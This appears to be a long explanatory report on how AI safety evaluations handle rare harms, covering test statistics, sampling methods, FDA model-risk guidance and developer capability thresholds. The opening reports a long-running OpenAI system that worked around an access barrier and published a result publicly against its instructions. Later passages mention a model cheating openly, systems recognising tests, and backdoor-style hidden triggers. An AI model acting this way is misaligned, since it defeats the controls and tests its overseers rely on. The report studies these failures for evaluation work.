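Tests can also miss failures for reasons unrelated to whether the system recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a system that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Staff who used the system under monitoring saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

Earlier systems usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it worked for about an hour to get around a barrier to outside access, then published a result on a public website. OpenAI had told it to share the result only inside the company, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing it. The incident happened during an internal evaluation, though that evaluation was meant to measure research ability.

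A short test can be misleading about a system that will run for much longer, even if the system behaves the same way from hour to hour. Suppose a system has a 1% chance in each hour of finding a way around a restriction. It will fail in about 1% of one-hour tests, but in about 63% of 100-hour runs.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It also trained the system to remember its instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

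The new evaluations should help OpenAI catch similar failures, but they are based on problems staff had already seen. A system that can work for much longer may fail in ways this one did not.

### What black-box tests cannot rule out

In a black-box test, evaluators see only a system's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) argues mathematically that such tests cannot put a reliable limit on the risk in use if harmful behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare or absent in the tests.

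The argument compares a safe system with one that behaves identically except when the condition holds. Let *ε* be the share of tests in which the condition holds, *δ* the share of real uses in which it holds, and *L* the extra harm the unsafe system then does, on a scale from 0 to 1. If evaluators run *m* random tests, any method of estimating the risk will have an average error, for at least one of the two systems, of at least

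$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the condition holds in half of real uses but only 1 in 1,000 tests, and that the unsafe system always does harm when it holds. With 100 tests, there is about a 90% chance that the condition never comes up. Both systems then produce the same results, although the risk is 0 for one and 50% for the other. An estimate of 25% would be wrong by 25 percentage points for either system. Srivastava's formula gives a minimum error of only about 11 points because its proof is conservative.

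Evaluators who run 2,996 tests have a 95% chance of meeting this condition at least once. But if it never occurs in tests, *ε* is 0, and running more tests does not reduce the guaranteed error.

The argument assumes that evaluators have no sample of real use and that the condition is more common in use than in the tests. These assumptions are often realistic and do not require the system to be deceptive. Srivastava describes a self-driving car that was rarely driven in snow during testing and now belongs to someone in a snowy region. However, evaluators who think of snow can test the car in it.

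Srivastava has a separate result for evaluators who choose their tests as they go. It covers conditions scattered so thoroughly that no choice of tests is better than a random one. On average, such a condition is as rare in use as in the tests, so the guaranteed error is much smaller. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a condition that is common in use but practically impossible for evaluators to find, with the assumption that someone with a secret key creates the inputs that trigger the harm. That might describe deliberate sabotage, but ordinary training seems unlikely to produce it.

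The least realistic assumption is that the unsafe system gives no sign of the problem until the condition holds. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated fairly openly. Srivastava accepts that these are worst cases and don't imply that typical systems behave this way. Clean black-box results therefore cannot guarantee safety by themselves, but the argument doesn't establish how likely any particular system is to be unsafe.

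### Making the tests more informative

An AI system might misbehave only when it sees no signs of a test and so takes the situation to be real. GPT-5.2 classed only about 1 in 10,000 scheming tests as real. If the system recognised these tests equally well, evaluators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance that it took at least one to be real. If they replayed conversations instead, it would take about 95 in 100 to be real. Making tests more realistic can therefore help far more than running more artificial ones.

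Realistic details may not be enough to keep a system from recognizing a test, though. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Nayan and colleagues recommend giving a system the same task in test-like and ordinary wording and reporting the difference. They also recommend including harmless requests to show how much results vary for other reasons.

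Evaluators can also look inside the system for signs of the hidden condition. Srivastava calculates how many samples they would need to estimate the risk with an imperfect detector. But they would have to know how often the detector is wrong, and the samples must come from real use, so they are not available before release.

Monitoring a limited release can reveal failures even if the system recognises every test, because the monitoring covers real use. OpenAI could withdraw its long-running system after the unwanted publication, but withdrawing a system after its first failure would be too late if that failure killed someone.

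## How much testing rare and severe harms require

Evaluators have to look for potentially fatal failures before release, but they will probably not see a rare one. A null result, meaning a test run in which the harmful behaviour never appears, is some evidence that the system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on the number of trials and the rarity of the harm.

### The rule of three

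Suppose a system fails with the same probability, *p*, on every trial, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a null result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

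$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system refuses all of them, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/520, or 0.577%. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.574%, about 1 in 174.

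This is a weak guarantee for a popular system. With a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 daily failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, evaluators need 2,995 trials without a failure, and to lower it to 1 in a million they need about 3 million.

### From a null result to a decision

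The rule of three does not settle whether to release a system. Kaur connects null results to the acceptance rule, which requires the odds that a system is unsafe to be no more than 1 divided by the loss ratio. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Either the system is unsafe and fails at a rate *p*ᵤ, or it is safe and fails at a lower rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio, Λ₀, is the probability of a null result in *n* trials if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe:

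$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds that a system is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after a test with no failures. Suppose an unsafe system fails on one in 1,000 prompts and a safe one fails half as often. For a test of 520 prompts, Λ₀ is 0.77, so someone who thought the system was as likely to be unsafe as safe should lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 44%.

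With a loss ratio of 100 and even starting odds, Λ₀ has to be 0.01 or less, which means that

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)}$$

If an unsafe system fails once in 100 trials and a safe one once in 200, the top of the fraction is −4.605 and the bottom is −0.005038. The result is 914.1, so evaluators need 915 trials without a failure. The same calculation for other rates gives:

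| Failure rate of an unsafe system | Trials needed if a safe system never fails | If it fails half as often | If it fails nine-tenths as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 915 | 4,562 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 9,204 | 46,008 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 92,097 | 460,474 |

Kaur gives correct figures, but only for a safe system that fails half as often as the unsafe one. Kaur chose a half because safety reports claim that improvement most often. The other columns show that the number of trials needed depends heavily on this choice. Distinguishing an unsafe system from a slightly better one takes about ten times as many trials as distinguishing it from one that never fails.

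The rarity of the harm affects the number of trials far more than the loss ratio does. A harm that is ten times as rare needs about ten times as many trials. But the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the loss ratio, so at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the trials needed only from 9,204 to 13,806. The starting odds have a moderate effect. If the odds that the system was unsafe were 1 to 9 before the test, 4,813 trials would be enough at a loss ratio of 100. Severe harms need many trials mainly because people tolerate them only at very low rates.

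Kaur assumes that no one can run more than 100,000 trials. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a test needs 921,028 trials, and Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. But the limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost. OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million conversations in one study, whereas even 10,000 trials may be too many when experts have to grade every answer by hand.

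Comparing two systems can take more testing than judging one. Evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% in the old version to 0.5% in the new one. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

### When one failure tells more than none

The same method shows what to conclude from exactly one failure. Its likelihood ratio is

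$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

For 520 trials, and a safe system that fails half as often as an unsafe one, the odds that the system is unsafe change as follows:

| Failure rate of an unsafe system | After no failures, multiply the odds by | After one failure, multiply them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
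| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When the harm is very rare, evaluators learn almost nothing from a null result, because even an unsafe system would probably produce one. A single failure nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe. As the harm becomes more common, an unsafe system is less likely to produce a null result, so a null result becomes more informative. For 520 trials, a null result and a single failure are equally informative when an unsafe system fails about once in 750 trials.

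Above that point, a null result changes the odds more than a single failure does, as Kaur says, but both can change them in the same direction. If an unsafe system fails once in 100 trials, a null result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 14, and a single failure divides them by about 7. Even the failure is evidence of safety, because an unsafe system would fail about five times in 520 trials and a safe one two or three times. A single failure is evidence against safety only if an unsafe system fails less than about once in 375 trials. A null result is therefore stronger than a failure that points the other way only when the unsafe system's failure rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

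### Procedures that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Evaluators can make a null result more informative by adding prompts, but a better procedure may do so far more cheaply.

Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to lower the odds as much. Three failed campaigns would divide the odds by 729, more than enough when the loss ratio is 100 and the starting odds are even.

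Even a campaign that usually succeeds may provide little evidence when it fails. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, each failure lowers the odds that a system is unsafe by only a third, and evaluators need 12 failures to divide those odds by 100. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure is no evidence at all. Developers often report an attack's success rate, but readers also need to know how often the attack succeeds against safe systems.

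These rates are invented, and real ones are difficult to measure. Evaluators can measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe systems by trying it on a system they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish the result. Measuring the rate for safe systems is harder, because evaluators need a system they already know is safe. If a system recognises the test, the campaign could also be less informative than its record suggests.

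Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes. If an expert tries a hundred prompts in one campaign, each based on the reply to the last, counting them as a hundred independent trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A second trial starts over with a different operator or a new random seed, and carries nothing over from the first.

### Similar prompts count for less

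Ordinary benchmark prompts are rarely independent either. Designers often produce many versions of a question from one template, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and *ρ* measures how strongly outcomes within a family are correlated, from 0 for independent outcomes to 1 for identical ones. With families of 25 prompts and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2% instead of 0.57%.

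Kaur warns that this correction is rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, still twice the original.

Evaluators can also change the bound by choosing what to count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of whether an evaluation procedure accepts components it should reject. The procedure wrongly accepted none of the 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its rate of wrong acceptances, within the 20% limit set in advance. Counting each component once for each condition it was tested under gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%. Using the lower bound means assuming that results for the same component under different conditions are independent.

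A published report may not contain enough information to calculate the rate of harm in the right unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic tried 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and found that four of the prompts (1.2%) had produced a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The right unit is the reply, because that is what users receive, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

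### From test prompts to real requests

Even thousands of independent prompts would not establish an upper limit on how often the system fails in deployment without an assumption about how the prompts relate to real requests. The system may fail only under conditions that the prompts never include, as in Srivastava's argument about black-box tests.

One could assume that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, and that the system's failure rate on each kind is the same in both. The overall failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 520 prompts without a failure give an upper bound of about 5.7%. This bound is loose, but people can check the assumption behind it. The assumption would be hard to defend for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that the evaluators did not try.

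Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. On other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real messages, so using both does not ensure that the test covers real use.

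The comparison shows that these benchmarks do not represent ordinary conversations, which is unsurprising because they are lists of harmful requests. Kaur acknowledges that they could still resemble real attacks, which matter more for catastrophic harm. To find out, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Similarity of wording is also only indirect evidence, since a system might fail equally often on two sets of prompts that look quite different.

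### How far to trust the numbers

The most obvious objection to Kaur's figures is that evaluators must assume a failure rate to work out how many trials they need, but the failure rate is what they are trying to find out. Kaur calls the assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative" because developers have published few real ones.

Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by treating the rate as a limit. If a hospital would reject any system that fails more than once in 1,000 cases, it can use 1 in 1,000 in the calculation without measuring anything. But the calculation still considers only two failure rates, the limit and one lower rate, whereas a real system could fail at any rate. The table gives only the order of magnitude for the size of a sensible test.

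Dependence between trials is a less serious objection to Kaur's conclusion about rare harms. When prompts are similar, a null result is less informative, so evaluators would need even more trials than the table gives.

The paper is also a preprint by one author at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. This hardly matters for the formulas, which are old and easy to check, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the comparison with real messages, which other researchers would have to repeat to verify.

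### Sampling the risky cases more often

Researchers can estimate how often some rare failures happen without waiting for them to occur naturally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

They first create an altered version of the system by adding a pattern to its internal calculations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then sample replies from the altered system and give each one a weight, which is its probability under the original system divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate of the original failure rate is

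$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of replies, *P*(*xᵢ*) and *Q*(*xᵢ*) are the probabilities that the original and altered systems give reply *xᵢ*, and *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the altered system gives a harmful reply in 50 of 500 samples, and each of those replies is 1,000 times less likely from the original system. The 50 replies together count as 0.05 of a reply, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original system directly would take about 10,000 replies to find one harmful reply.

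Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight systems. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it did not cover the rarest failures. For one request, the method estimated the chance of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by ordinary sampling. The method also requires access to the system's internal parameters and uses another AI system to classify replies as harmful.

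The altered system also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original system occasionally gives harmful advice in the form of a story and the altered one almost never does, a small sample will miss those failures and the estimate will usually be too low. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of producing a representative sample of a system's rare failures. The researchers collected a billion short replies from a small system to see its real failures, at rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. None of the methods was both efficient and faithful. Writing special instructions for the system was efficient, but the resulting failures were still quite unlike the real ones. Training a copy of the system on real failures worked better, but the researchers first had to find those failures by ordinary sampling, which such methods are supposed to avoid.

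Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original system but change how they divide their sampling effort. They generate many replies a few words at a time and group the unfinished replies by signs that they may become harmful. They copy replies in the small groups and drop some from the large ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the sorting is poor.

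In a test with 1,024 samples and three kinds of harmful request, their estimates were wrong by 14 to 26%, compared with 31 to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The failures in that test were not very rare, with rates between 0.25% and 4%. In another test, the true rate was about 1 in 80,000. The average over 40 runs was within 5% of that rate for the best versions of the method, but single runs typically varied by more than the rate itself. The most efficient version in this test was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

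Some methods can also wrongly return an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) looked for inputs that would make very small systems produce a particular word, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs sometimes found none and so gave an estimate of zero, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of safety.

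Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depended on how bad underestimates were compared with overestimates. Their own method generally did better when the two were about equally bad, but an older method that tended to estimate too high could do better when underestimates were much worse. A biased estimate can therefore be better suited to a safety decision, as long as it errs in the safer direction.

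### Asking the same thing thousands of times

Most benchmarks use each prompt only once or a few times, although an AI system can reply differently each time. When Angell and colleagues sampled one reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, it replied harmfully at least once to 74% of them. The second figure matters too when many people use a system. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

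Repeated sampling can also reveal differences between systems. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four systems about 90 prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times each. With more samples, every system failed at least once on more of the prompts.

The gap between the two models' failure rates depended on what counted as a failure. If only harmful replies count, Broadwater's results imply about 5,400 failures per 100,000 replies for Google's Gemma and 1,300 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so Gemma failed about 4 times as often. Counting every reply that should have been a refusal raises that ratio to 11. Counting gibberish as well lowers it to 2.5, because GPT-OSS produced much more gibberish than Gemma.

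Repeating a prompt gives a precise failure rate for that prompt but little information about others. Broadwater's 9,000 replies per system came from only 90 prompts, and Broadwater calls the assumption that the replies are independent an approximation. Angell and colleagues had another AI system reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Evaluators who had sampled only the original wording would have thought a harmful reply to this request practically impossible.

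### Forecasting the worst request

Some requests are much more likely than others to cause a failure, and a larger group of users will probably send worse ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a much smaller test how likely the worst request is to cause a failure. They estimate the probability of failure for each test request and assume that the pattern in the ten highest continues as the number of requests grows.

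They assume that −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of failure for the worst request, shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third twice more, the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

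Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. If the forecast is 1%, the true value could be 0.1% or 10%, so the forecast is accurate enough only when the acceptable limit is far from 1%. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which may differ from the probability that it would give useful instructions.

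The method explicitly assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. It accounts for the difference in scale between testing and deployment but not for differences in what people ask.

### Showing that a failure is possible

For some decisions, evaluators need to know only whether a system can cause a harm, not how often. If a red team gets a system to produce working instructions for a weapon and can repeat the result, it has shown that the system has this ability. Kaur points out that the strength of this evidence depends mainly on the chance of a false positive, such as instructions that do not actually work. If that chance is 1%, the finding can multiply the odds that the system has the ability by up to 100.

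Finding no failure does not prove that a system is incapable of it, because the system may have the ability without having shown it in testing. Searching for a single failure is therefore a good basis for adding safeguards but a poor one for removing them. It also cannot show whether the safeguards make the failure rare enough, so evaluators still need to estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Evidence other than tests of the system's replies

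For harms too rare to measure, Kaur suggests using other evidence, such as what researchers find inside the system, structured expert judgement, and trials that compare how well people do a task with and without the system's help. Such a trial can show how much the system helps people. Counting harmful replies can't show this, because instructions that look dangerous may add nothing to what a novice could find elsewhere, and a series of harmless-looking answers may help a great deal.

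Kaur has not worked out how much to rely on these kinds of evidence, and some of them have the same statistical problem. If 40 novices try to make a dangerous substance with a system's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the rule of three. Expert judgement also has weaknesses, but they are harder to see because there is no such formula for it.

Developers can also limit what a system is able to do. If it cannot send data out of a company, they do not need to estimate how often it would do so if it could. They have to test the barrier that stops it instead, and that may fail too. OpenAI's long-running system spent about an hour getting around a barrier.

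## How regulators and AI developers tie the standard to the stakes

Evaluators can calculate how many trials they need to test whether failures stay below a limit, but someone has to choose the limit. Medical regulators and AI developers both try to base that choice on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Their methods differ and rarely produce a numerical limit.

### Model risk in medical engineering

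The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard ASME V&V 40 covers computer simulations of medical devices. "V&V" stands for verification, which is checking that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation, which is comparing the results with measurements. Under the standard, engineers need stronger evidence when the "model risk" is higher. Model risk combines how much the simulation influences a decision with how bad a wrong decision would be.

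Suppose a company simulates whether a metal plate for broken bones will crack. The simulation's influence is high if the company has no other evidence, and lower if it also bends 50 real plates in a laboratory, because the laboratory test will probably expose a serious mistake in the simulation. The consequence depends on what the plate is for, since a cracked plate is usually worse in a thigh than in a finger. Both factors depend on how the simulation is used, so the same software can carry a low risk in one project and a high risk in another.

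The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, adopted this approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance covers simulations based on physics or known mechanisms. It does not cover standalone AI systems, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

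In January 2025 the agency proposed a similar approach for AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A footnote credits ASME V&V 40 for the main concepts. The draft does not cover AI that companies use to discover drugs or to reduce office work.

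In these cases the AI system is a model in the philosophers' sense. A system that predicts which patients will react badly to a drug stands in for the patients, much as a model hull in a tank stands in for a ship. Engineers can use physics to argue that a simulation of one metal plate will also work for a slightly thicker one. Developers usually have no such argument for a system that has learned patterns from past patients, so the case for relying on it depends more on test data from similar patients.

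The FDA also defines "context of use" more broadly than Parker does. Parker defines it as the users, their method and their circumstances, and treats the purpose separately. The FDA defines it as the AI system's role and scope in answering a particular question, including whether people will also use other evidence. If a company combines the system's prediction with a blood test, it changes the context of use under the FDA's definition, even if the question stays the same.

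### Seven steps for Drug A

The draft has seven steps, which the FDA illustrates with an imaginary Drug A:

1. Define the question. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The results showed that some people were at low risk. The company developing the drug now asks which participants do not need to stay.
2. Define the context of use. An AI system will predict each participant's risk from laboratory results and other facts recorded before the dose. Nothing else will determine who goes home.
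3. Assess the model risk. The system's influence is high because the company will use no other evidence. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.
4. Plan how to show that the system is credible. The company describes the system, its training and the tests it will run on separate data, for example from a different trial. The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria for a high-risk use and may ask for much more information.
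5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the system is adequate for the context of use.

If the system is not adequate, the company can use other evidence as well, which reduces the system's influence. It can also test more rigorously, add training data, change the type of system, narrow the context of use, or introduce controls that make a wrong prediction less harmful.

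The FDA's example stops after the third step, but the last step might work as follows, using invented figures. Suppose the company tests the system on records from the earlier trials and finds that it would have sent 300 participants home, none of whom had the reaction. At 95% confidence, the true rate among similar people could still be as high as about 1%.

Now suppose the company gives everyone who goes home a monitor that summons help in time in 90% of reactions. The highest plausible rate of untreated reactions falls from 1% to 0.1%. The same evidence about the system now supports a much safer plan, even though the system is no more accurate. The monitor needs its own test, because if it works in only half of reactions, the rate could be as high as 0.5%.

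The draft does not state whether 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% would be acceptable. It asks companies to report confidence intervals but leaves the tolerance and the required confidence to the company's plan and discussions with the agency.

### How much influence the AI system really has

In the FDA's other example, a manufacturer uses cameras and an AI system to check whether every vial of Drug B contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch by another method, so the FDA rates the system's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

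Whether this rating makes sense depends on the kind of mistake. If the filling machine underfills a whole batch, the manufacturer will find the fault by checking a sample. If it underfills 1 vial in 100 and the manufacturer checks 20 at random, the sample will contain no faulty vial about 82% of the time. The manufacturer therefore relies almost entirely on the AI system to detect scattered faults, and the system's influence is closer to high than to low.

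National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. The FDA told the manufacturer that an authorised person had to review and clear any AI agent's output. The article raises the questions of how much review is enough and whether a more reliable system would need less.

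Human review does not reduce an AI system's influence if the reviewer approves whatever the system produces. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to test the person and the AI system together when both take part in a decision. That is the right test, because having a reviewer in place doesn't show whether they catch nine in ten of the system's mistakes or none.

Model risk also gives less weight to the harm of being too cautious. For Drug A this hardly matters, since an unnecessary night in hospital is much less serious than an untreated reaction. It matters more for a chatbot that tells people whether to go to an emergency department. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA acknowledged that it may be unsafe to send too many people for urgent care, as well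 as too few.

In that paper, the FDA proposed to rate generative AI devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also asked whether a device is riskier when patients use it than when doctors do, because patients may be less able to tell whether an answer is reliable. Parker makes a similar point, that a model can be adequate for one group of users and inadequate for another.

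### The status of the FDA's rules

The 2025 draft is not binding, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. According to its announcement, the FDA based the draft on experience that included more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016. *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, the agency's list of new drug guidance, included no final version as of October 20, 2026. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* also lists the document as awaiting completion.

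The delay may continue. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left by July, although the acting commissioner said AI remained a priority. The FDA's drug centre still plans other guidance on AI. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the centre's July agenda added a document on checking AI-based software in drug manufacturing and clinical studies.

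Regulators have also completed M15, a related international guideline on the use of models in drug development. The European Medicines Agency's committee adopted it in January 2026, and the FDA published its final version on June 3. RAPS's *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development* reports that M15 keeps the question, the context of use, the model's influence, the consequences of a wrong decision and the resulting model risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), says M15 expressly covers AI models. Companies can therefore expect regulators to use the same basic approach in this area, even though the FDA's AI guidance is still a draft.

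The FDA takes a similar view of laboratory methods that replace animal tests. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing*, the agency warns that using a method in one review does not mean it approves the method in general. A company that wants to use the method to test another drug, or to test for another kind of harm, may need new evidence.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced AI systems usually start from what a system can do. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could create new ways. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

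In biology, a system reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed to having adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a system. For a system at the Critical level, it also required safeguards during development, because a system that dangerous could do harm before release.

These thresholds cover only part of what the FDA calls model risk, because they describe possible consequences but not how much a particular test influences the decision to release. It is also hard to measure whether a system has reached them. Evaluators can count how many questions about viruses a system answers correctly, but they then have to judge whether a novice with those answers could make something dangerous.

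A threshold for an AI system also does not settle whether a product built on it is safe. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, point out that a product adds tools, permissions and access to data. Their examples include a security assistant that correctly summarises the scans it ran but never scanned the most important machines. A test of its summaries would not reveal this. A product can also be safer than the system it is built on, if its access controls stop a dangerous reply from doing any damage.

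### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

When a test does not settle whether a system has crossed a threshold, a developer can treat the system as though it has. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In the system card, OpenAI classified the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly added safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the need for them.

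A developer can reasonably believe that a system lacks a dangerous ability and still act as though the system has it. This follows from the acceptance rule when one of the two possible mistakes would be much worse than the other. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that a system could help a novice make a weapon, and that wrongly treating the system as harmless would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. The developer should add the safeguards, because 3% is above the threshold of about 1% that this ratio implies.

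The precaution also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. If they had to add safeguards only after a test showed danger, a test too weak to detect any would save them that work. Because they have to add safeguards until a test rules danger out, a weak test costs them money and makes the system less useful.

But "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning without a required level of confidence, because nobody can rule out a dangerous ability with complete certainty. One company might consider an ability ruled out if the probability that the model has it is at most 1%, and another if it is at most 10%. If the same test results led both to estimate a probability of 3%, the first would add safeguards and the second would not, although both could truthfully describe their policies in the same words.

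The classification also doesn't determine whether to release the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with safeguards, so the decision depended on whether those safeguards worked. In the FDA's terms, the company shifted influence from its capability test to its safeguard tests. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and its failures are independent. Someone who tries 300 different requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The evidence required about the filter should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker can make before the company notices.

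### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. In September, it classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*, making it the first system it had placed at that level. It began a limited release two days later, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

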